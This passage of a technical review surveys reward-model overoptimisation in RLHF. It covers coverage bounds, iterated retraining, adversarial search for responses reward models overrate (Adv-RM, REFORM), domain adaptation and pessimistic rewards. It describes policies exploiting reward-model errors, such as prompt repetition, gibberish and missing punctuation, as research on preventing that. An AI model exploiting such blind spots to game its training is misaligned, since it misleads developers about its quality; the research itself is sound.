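The first test of the method was a toy problem with a known reward, in which the action was two numbers and the reward model had only four hidden units. Ordinary training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Refitting the reward model with the full importance weights produced a policy close to the best possible one in three rounds.

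The language-model experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model acted as the gold model. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference responses, as a percentage, according to the gold model.

| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary RL | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
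| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, by a wide margin on summaries and a small one on the chatbot task. Only the first row averages three runs; each of the others reports a single run. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B looks inflated by a poor baseline, since plain DPO reached 64.8% on the same task. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 70.4% with two refits. The refits lengthened training by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

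### Did the weights do the work?

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced $w$ with a damped version:

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction inside the brackets can't exceed 10, however large $w$ becomes, so no pair can weigh more than $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still weighs 0.95, and its weight would halve only if it became about $e^{693}$ times less likely. The refitted reward models were therefore trained on almost the same loss as the original one.

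An ablation on summaries with Pythia 1B also suggests that most of the gain came from moving the starting point of the KL penalty rather than from refitting the reward model. Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the starting point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also refits the reward model, reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Each figure comes from a single run, and the win rate on this task varied by two or three points between runs, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% means little.

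Refitting the reward model might help even with equal weights, since a new model makes different random errors from the one the policy has learned to exploit. The ablations don't test refitting with equal weights. Stronger weights didn't do better. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 without the mixture in the denominator gave 72.2% instead of 74.3%.

The mathematical argument does not depend on these results, and the toy experiment, which used full weights, supports it. The language-model results are good evidence for training in stages with a moving KL penalty, but weak evidence that importance weights repaired the reward model.

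### Bounds on the error after a shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how far the learned reward can misjudge a policy. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model learned, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the policy now produces. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $e$ is the reward model's error on a response, then

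$$\big|\mathbb E_{D_\theta}[e]\big|\ \le\ \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}}_{\text{coverage coefficient } \mathcal C}\ \times\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The proof rewrites the policy's average error as an importance-weighted average over the training distribution and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second factor in the resulting bound is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. The coverage coefficient $\mathcal C$ is 1 if the policy's distribution matches the training distribution and grows as the policy moves to responses that were rare in training.

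Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.05, and the policy now writes half of its responses in a style that made up 1% of the training data. The coverage coefficient is then about 5, and the bound allows an average error of 0.25. An error that large is possible, because a reward model that overrates the rare style by 0.5 and makes no other mistakes has a root-mean-square error of exactly 0.05 on the training data and an average error of 0.25 on the new policy.

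Training moves the policy towards high scores, so it can move the policy towards styles that the reward model overrates. A policy that moved at random would be unlikely to move towards those styles.

The bound soon becomes too loose to use for long responses. The coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of $D_\theta$ from $D_{\text{train}}$. If the prompts stay the same and the policy moves by a KL divergence of 10, which is only 0.05 per token in a 200-token response, the coefficient is at least 148. The reward model's training error would then have to be below 0.007 for the bound to fall below 1, the full range of the reward. Tang and colleagues also note that the training error normally cannot be observed in this form, because the labels give only preferences.

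They show that $\mathcal C$ is at most the product of a coefficient for the prompts and one for the responses. This result is more useful for locating the source of a failure. If developers fit a reward model on casual conversation and then use it on legal questions, filtering responses by likelihood won't remove the mismatch in prompts.

By this definition, even a few fresh pairs can limit the coefficient. If a share $c$ of the training data comes from the current policy on the same prompts, the ratio inside the coefficient never exceeds $1/c$, so $\mathcal C$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt c$. With a share of 10%, the limit is about 3.2, however far the policy has moved from the rest of the data. Tang and colleagues also recommend collecting preference data closer to the policy, but they don't derive a rule for how much to collect.

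### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also rank responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score.

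In three of their five settings, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others, so prompts, responses and labels could all differ. The fourth changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles. The fifth kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B, judged by GPT-4.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit rewards were equally good, and the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and a maximum of 7% across the five settings with distribution shift, apparently relative to the explicit model.

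One suggestion is that the implicit reward depends on how well the policy models text, which is harder than telling two responses apart. The problem may be worse for unfamiliar responses, because the implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over every token, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with quality.

The difference affected further training. An instruction-tuned Gemma-2B was first trained with DPO, then went through two more rounds of training on new responses that the policy wrote and that were labeled with one of the two rewards. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after the initial DPO to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

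This is evidence about which reward performs better under a distribution shift, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. It doesn't separate likely responses from unlikely ones, even in the setting where only the responses changed.

### Newer tests across datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models trained on a weaker model's labels. A small model, such as Llama-3.2-1B, was trained on one dataset's original preference labels and then labelled more pairs to train a larger model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each reward model on its own dataset and on the other two in its group.

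When trained in the ordinary way on the weak labels, the larger models fell an average of 1.0 point short of the accuracy that the original labels would have given on their own dataset. On the other datasets they fell 6.4 points short. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. The remaining 5.2 points persist when the reward model learns from the original labels, so the change of dataset causes them. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would have missed most of the loss.

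Part of the 5.2 points may reflect disagreement between labellers rather than error in the usual sense. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles, labelling instructions and the preferences themselves, and Le and colleagues say that their tests can't separate the effects of these differences. Two groups of labellers may disagree, for example, about whether a cautious refusal is better than a partial answer. A reward model trained on one group's labels would then score badly on the other's, even if it interpreted every response correctly.

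Training the larger model with a penalty that keeps its hidden states close to those of the pre-trained model reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points. The method sometimes failed. For example, a Qwen3-8B reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points less accurate than its weak teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is also a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Raychev and colleagues used pairs of human-written stories to train judges that gave a verdict immediately and judges that wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126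 Elo points.

Training the same judge for longer had a similar effect. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3% accuracy.

Distribution shift could explain this, because the judges were trained on human-written stories and then had to compare stories by a changing model, but Raychev and colleagues don't claim that it does. The training methods also differed, with supervised fine-tuning for the immediate judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges.

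The gold judge is a reward model fitted to Reddit votes on human stories, and it too had to score text unlike its training data. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line, but the gold rating didn't reveal this repetition. A different judge model preferred the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. If the gold judge shares some of the smaller judges' errors, the gold-model setup will underestimate overoptimisation.

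### Distance alone doesn't predict failure

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a reward that stayed reliable on a policy that was not used to calibrate it. The researchers calibrated the reward once, on answers from four models including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and froze it. They then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning and checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat throughout training.

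This may have been easier because the answers were objectively right or wrong, the calibration data came from four different models, and calibration adjusts how scores map to probabilities without teaching the model a new standard of quality. Still, the result shows that a reward model need not fail when the policy differs from the models that produced its training data.

A reward model can also be unreliable on responses close to its training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that policies trained by DPO with a larger $\beta$ wrote responses closer to the reward model's training data, measured by the angle between the reward model's hidden states, but separately trained reward models disagreed more about those responses. The paper attributes this to the responses' low diversity. Disagreement is only an indirect sign of error, since reward models can also agree on a wrong score, but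 this result is still a reason to measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from distance.

### What a likelihood threshold does to reach

A reward model's reach is how far the policy can move before the model's rankings become unreliable. According to the account above, filtering the training pairs by likelihood under the starting policy should make the reward model more accurate near that policy but shorten its reach.

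Suppose the threshold keeps 60% of the responses, and the policy writes only responses that would pass. Each of these is now 1.67 times as common in the training data, so the coverage coefficient $\mathcal C$ falls by 23%. But the dataset is also 40% smaller. If the root-mean-square error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as it is for many well-specified models, it rises by 29%, which exactly cancels the fall in $\mathcal C$. The benefit on responses the policy is likely to write then has to come from misspecification, because a reward model that can't fit all the responses no longer loses accuracy on likely ones by also fitting unlikely ones.

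If the likelihood threshold excludes a response from the training data and the policy later gives that response any probability, the density ratio between the policy and the training data is infinite, and so the theoretical error bound becomes infinite too. The reward model will still score the response, and the score may be right, but the model will not have trained on any pair that includes it.

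The effect of excluding unlikely responses from the preference data depends on what the policy learns to produce. Some excluded responses are in a style that training will never bring the policy near, and discarding them does the reward model little harm. Others are better answers that the policy can't yet write but that training is supposed to make likely. A likelihood threshold removes both kinds. A strong KL penalty or a short training run makes the narrower data safer by keeping the policy near its starting point. If a developer uses the reward model only to choose between samples from the starting policy, its accuracy on responses that policy is unlikely to produce hardly matters.

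Removing some responses can also weaken what the reward model learns about the responses that remain. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed datasets in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples. If the rejected response is a separate random sample and each individual response is rare, their result for the learned reward becomes approximately

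$$r(x,y)\approx(N-1)\log F(x,y)+c(x)$$

where $F(x,y)$ is the share of samples that are no better than $y$, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Take two responses that are better than 90% and 50% of the samples. With $N=4$, the learned gap between them is $3\log(0.9/0.5)$, about 1.8. If a filter removes many of the responses of intermediate quality, the same two might end up at 90% and 80%, and the gap would shrink to 0.35. The ranking is still correct, but the reward model needs more data to learn such a small gap reliably. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise placing many samples between the responses that the reward model will later have to tell apart. A likelihood filter takes no account of quality, so it may remove exactly those samples.

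None of the experiments above measured how a likelihood threshold affects reach. The response-shift test by Lin and colleagues changed the model that wrote the responses, but not how likely the training pairs were. To measure the effect, researchers could train three reward models: one on all the pairs, one on the pairs that pass the threshold, and one on a random subset of the same size. They would then compare each model's rankings with a gold model's, or preferably with people's, on responses from policies at increasing KL divergence from the starting policy. If the account above is right, the filtered model should rank the nearest policy's responses more accurately than the random-subset model does, but become less accurate than that model as the divergence grows. A developer could use the divergence at which their accuracies cross to decide how far to train before collecting new pairs.

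## Widening the range a reward model can judge

Fresh labels on the current policy's responses widen the range a reward model can judge, but they are expensive. Cheaper methods search for the reward model's mistakes, apply old labels to new kinds of text, or lower the scores of responses that the labels don't support. Each method needs some basis for judging unusual responses, and a wrong judgment can do more harm than no judgment.

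### Sampling, labelling and retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the loop that many developers use. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A labeller picks the better one.
3. The developer combines the new pairs with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the combined pairs, starting from the same checkpoint every time.
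5. The developer trains the policy against the new reward model.

The experiment ran for four rounds, with a Pythia policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the policies' gold scores rose. For most variants, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

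Keeping all the earlier pairs worked much better than training on the latest pairs alone or on a sample of constant size. Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient may explain why. After four rounds of equal size, a quarter of the pairs come from the latest policy, so the coefficient for that policy can't exceed 2. Using only the latest pairs would lower it to 1, but if the reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, training on a quarter of the data would double that error. In the worst case the two effects cancel, but the older pairs usually resemble the new ones enough that keeping them helps.

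The policy each round started from also mattered. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned policy every round was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Ackermann and colleagues had good results when they continued from the previous policy, but they refitted the reward model only once or twice. A developer who plans many rounds should probably keep the original policy as a fallback.

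The gold model both labelled the comparisons and graded the results, so the labels in this experiment are as good as labels can be. Human labellers are less consistent and cost more. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons, with three people judging each, would take 12,000 judgements, and the developer needs new judgements whenever the policy shifts again.

### Labelling only the unfamiliar pairs

One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to collect them where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues use an energy-based score to find responses unlike the reward model's training data. They ask a trusted judge about only those responses, then use the answers to update both the policy and the reward model. They report that the policy improved on MT-Bench and the reward model improved on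 RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send unfamiliar pairs to a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But the reasoning model writes its argument token by token, while a reward model needs only a single pass. If a policy writes four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, there are 60,000 pairs to compare, and sending them all to the judge would slow training badly.

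Their reward model reads both responses together and produces a raw score difference, which it divides by an uncertainty

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features of the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling constant, and the matrix $\Sigma$ has small values in directions that many training pairs share. If $\lambda=1$ and $\Sigma$ starts at 1 in every direction, then after 100 closely matched training pairs with a given feature, $\Sigma$ falls to about 0.04 in that direction. A new pair with the same feature then gets an uncertainty $u$ of 1.02. A pair whose only feature never appeared in training gets 1.41. Pairs with $u$ above a threshold go to the judge.

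They don't send a pair to the judge just because the raw difference is close to zero. Two familiar responses may be about equally good, in which case people would disagree about them too.

With the same number of calls to the judge, this rule gave more accurate preferences than sending pairs at random and produced better policies. The judge still got about one in five of the hard comparisons wrong, which limits the benefit. Its verdicts update only the policy, not the reward model, so the developer has to call the judge again when similar pairs come up. Neither method would catch a familiar-looking pair that the reward model confidently gets wrong.

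"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar to the reward model, not unlikely under the policy. During reinforcement learning, the current policy generates both responses in each pair, so nearly all responses would pass a likelihood threshold under that policy, but the reward model may never have trained on anything like them.

### Turning high-scoring mistakes into rejected responses

Waiting for the policy to produce responses that expose the reward model's errors by chance is slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, one of which is the target. The adversarial policy gets a high reward when the target scores a response above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt and the other reward model scores it very low. The second score has to be very low because two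 reward models can also give different scores to a good response.

Adversarial responses that pass a final check become the rejected responses. The chosen response in each pair is an ordinary sample from the supervised fine-tuned policy, picked from those that the target scores above average. No person labels the pairs. The method assumes that the adversarial response is worse, so the labels are reliable only if the check justifies that assumption.

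For this check, Bukharin and colleagues require a disagreement z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the two reward models' disagreement about a new response exceeds their average disagreement about ordinary responses. If ordinary disagreement averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cut-off is about 0.79. Under a normal distribution, only one ordinary response in 40 would exceed it.

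They set the cut-off this high because small disagreements are almost unrelated to quality. In an experiment with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for adversarial ones. A lower cut-off would label many good responses as bad.

The assumed label was usually right. Judged by a gold model, the target model ranked 99% of the adversarial pairs in the wrong order. A stricter test required the gold model to score the adversarial response far below ordinary ones, and the success rate was then 93% with the filter and 73% without it. For three public reward models, human annotators checked about 50 pairs each and confirmed the error in 100%, 83% and 79% of them. Some of the remaining pairs may be ties, but the assumed label is clearly more reliable for some reward models than for others.

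Each model had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. A developer would struggle to predict these weaknesses.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the search against the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. When they used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps with the adversarially trained reward model as with an ordinary one. In the gold-model experiment, the best policy was only slightly better than with the ordinary reward model, so the main benefit is that training can run longer before it harms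 the policy. This is useful because developers don't know in practice the best time to stop.

Adding more adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The procedure also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 processors. It can't find errors that both reward models share, and a developer comparing the two models would miss those errors too.

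### Searching among likely continuations

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for good responses that a reward model scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high. Their method, REFORM, builds each response one token at a time. To find a good response with a low score, it starts from a policy trained to give the preferred kind of answer. At each step it considers only the five tokens most likely under this policy, and picks among them mainly by how far they lower the reward model's score. To find a bad response with a high score, it starts from a policy trained on reversed labels and selects for high scores instead.

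A likelihood condition therefore remains, but its purpose is now to keep the text readable and, ideally, to keep a good response good while searching for an error in the reward. The method also includes a term for the token's log-probability, which is meant to preserve fluency. The published formula for good responses adds this term to a quantity that the search minimises. With a positive coefficient, that would favour unlikely tokens, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

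The condition is much looser than a perplexity threshold because it limits each token's rank, not its probability. In a peaked distribution, the fifth most likely token may have a probability of 0.001, and a response made entirely of such tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000. Some of the published examples contain garbled words. When Pathmanathan and Huang raised the limit from five tokens to ten, the search found more overvalued bad responses, but the text became harder to read. The likelihood of those bad responses is also measured under the policy with reversed preferences, so the policy that a developer wants to train might never write them.

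Each response gets its label from the policy that wrote it. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked a test sample and found that the search generally preserved the intended kind of response. The training pairs had no further human check, although Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding one. The risk of a wrong label is greatest when the search works too well, because a refusal that changes word by word to earn a low score may stop being a clear refusal. The label is then wrong, since the response deserves its low score.

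They searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, and meant to keep only the variants that reversed the ranking. On Anthropic-HH, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. That is two new pairs for every pair selected, so the published total probably includes variants that didn't reverse the ranking and were later dropped.

The robustness tests altered responses in four ways: adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the REFORM reward models less than that of ordinary ones, for both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic-HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test used 512 pairs,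 so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, and these losses may not be real.

The training set had to keep the original data, because training a reward model only on its mistakes can make it worse at judging pairs it previously got right. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the finished BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

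### Carrying old labels to new text

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses no labels for the unfamiliar responses. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. One network turns both into embeddings. A reward head learns preferences from the source pairs, while a second head, the critic, estimates how far apart the source and target embeddings are. Training adjusts the network to shrink this distance. The hope is that the reward head will work on both languages once the critic can no longer distinguish Korean embeddings from English ones.

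The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. If the target embeddings are a copy of the source embeddings shifted by three units, the distance is 3. Wu and Choudhury give a bound on the target error:

$$\epsilon_T\ \le\ \epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the average probabilities of a wrong preference in the source and target domains, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$, and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change between nearby inputs.

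As stated, the distance is between the prompts and responses themselves, which training can't change. DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings, but this doesn't guarantee correct preferences. Suppose the good source responses have an embedding of 1 and the bad ones 0. If the network gives the good target responses 0 and the bad ones 1, in equal numbers, the two distributions match perfectly and the reward model gets every target pair wrong. Unlabelled text can't rule this out. DIAL relies on good responses having something in common across domains that the network can find.

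For Gemma-2b trained on English answers from three Reddit forums, average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same accuracy as training on labelled pairs in each language gave. Accuracy also rose from 67.1% to 70.3% when the source text was formal and the target text was informal and full of errors. In another test, with only ten labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

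The results were weaker when the task itself changed. For a reward model trained on short argument fragments and tested on whole student essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556. Adding an ordinary text-prediction loss on the source data did about as well, at 0.562, and training on labelled essays gave 0.855.

None of these tests used a policy that changes during training. A developer could treat the updated policy's responses as the target domain, but if the policy has started to exploit the reward model, those responses are worse as a group than the labelled ones. Making the two groups indistinguishable would then hide the difference that the reward model needs to detect.

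### Lowering scores that the labels don't support

A pessimistic reward model also needs no new labels. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from the fact that many reward models fit the same preference data about equally well. Their method, PET, picks one that gives little credit to the responses that optimisation would select. It looks for the reward model $r$ that minimises

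$$V_r(\pi_{n,r})-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\eta\,\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's responses, and $\pi_{n,r}$ is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that $r$ scores highest. The last term is the usual loss on the labelled pairs, with weight $\eta$. Suppose two reward models fit the labels equally well, but one scores its best-of-$n$ responses five points above the reference policy's responses and the other only two points above. PET selects the second. The loss on the labels keeps the reward model from giving every response the same score.

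They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia 1B. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5-32B judge preferred the policy's summary to one written by a human, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while training against the pessimistic one still worked very far from the reference policy. This is further evidence that distance alone doesn't cause overoptimisation. The practical gain was small, because the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points behind. The gain was larger in best-of-64 sampling, where the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Combining the pessimistic reward model with the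 KL penalty did worse than using either alone.

The theoretical guarantee holds only if the reward model can represent the true reward, an assumption that Ackermann and colleagues reject. It also applies only to best-of-$n$ policies that stay within the dataset's coverage. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most $\log 64-63/64$, about 3.2, from the policy it samples from, so the guarantee does not explain a good result at a KL divergence of 114.

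PET avoids wrong labels by assuming that responses without support in the data deserve less credit. This protects against nonsense, but it also penalises good answers that resemble no labelled pair, and distinguishing them from nonsense requires new labels.

### Why the same pair can help a reward model and harm a policy

Two-sided filtering discards pairs with unlikely responses, while Adv-RM and REFORM deliberately create unusual responses. The two approaches select pairs for different reasons, and filtering supplies training data for the policy, whereas Adv-RM and REFORM supply it for the reward model.

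Training on an unlikely pair picked at random may change a reward model very little because, as in DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient depends on how the model already ranks it. The weight is 0.018 if the reward model already scores the chosen response four points above the rejected one, but 0.88, almost 50 times as large, if it scores the rejected response two points higher. Training on the second pair corrects an error in the ranking. This error matters when the rejected response has a falsely high score, as in Adv-RM, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores.

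The amount of unusual text in the training data matters less than whether the reward model gets it wrong. A method called RRM adds pairs that contain random responses to other prompts. When Bukharin and colleagues tried such responses as attacks, none of them fooled the reward model. Training on them still made a reward model noticeably more robust, but Adv-RM kept policy training stable for longer. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, RRM expanded the Anthropic-HH data eightfold and REFORM expanded it by 10%, but RRM gave less robustness on average.

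Whether the pair trains a reward model or the policy matters just as much. A reward model scores each response separately, and the scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. Lowering the score of a strange response therefore doesn't automatically raise the scores of others, although shared parameters can cause side effects, as the fall to 51.5% accuracy shows. DPO trains the policy directly, so running it on an adversarial pair can cause the squeezing effect if the rejected response is very unlikely under the policy.

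If the policy repeats the prompt only once in a billion responses but the reward model scores that response highly, a preference pair that has it as the rejected response belongs in the reward model's training data, because reinforcement learning might otherwise make it common. Using the same pair in DPO would mostly disturb responses that had nothing wrong with them. If the policy already repeats prompts often, the rejected response is within the policy's likelihood range, and DPO can use the pair too.

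REFORM's DPO experiment combines the two approaches. The reward model first learned from the unusual responses. The supervised fine-tuned policy then wrote two ordinary responses to each prompt, the improved reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The resulting policy was less harmful than one trained on the original reward model's labels, with similar readability and slightly less diversity. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't run DPO directly on the unusual pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm that would have done.
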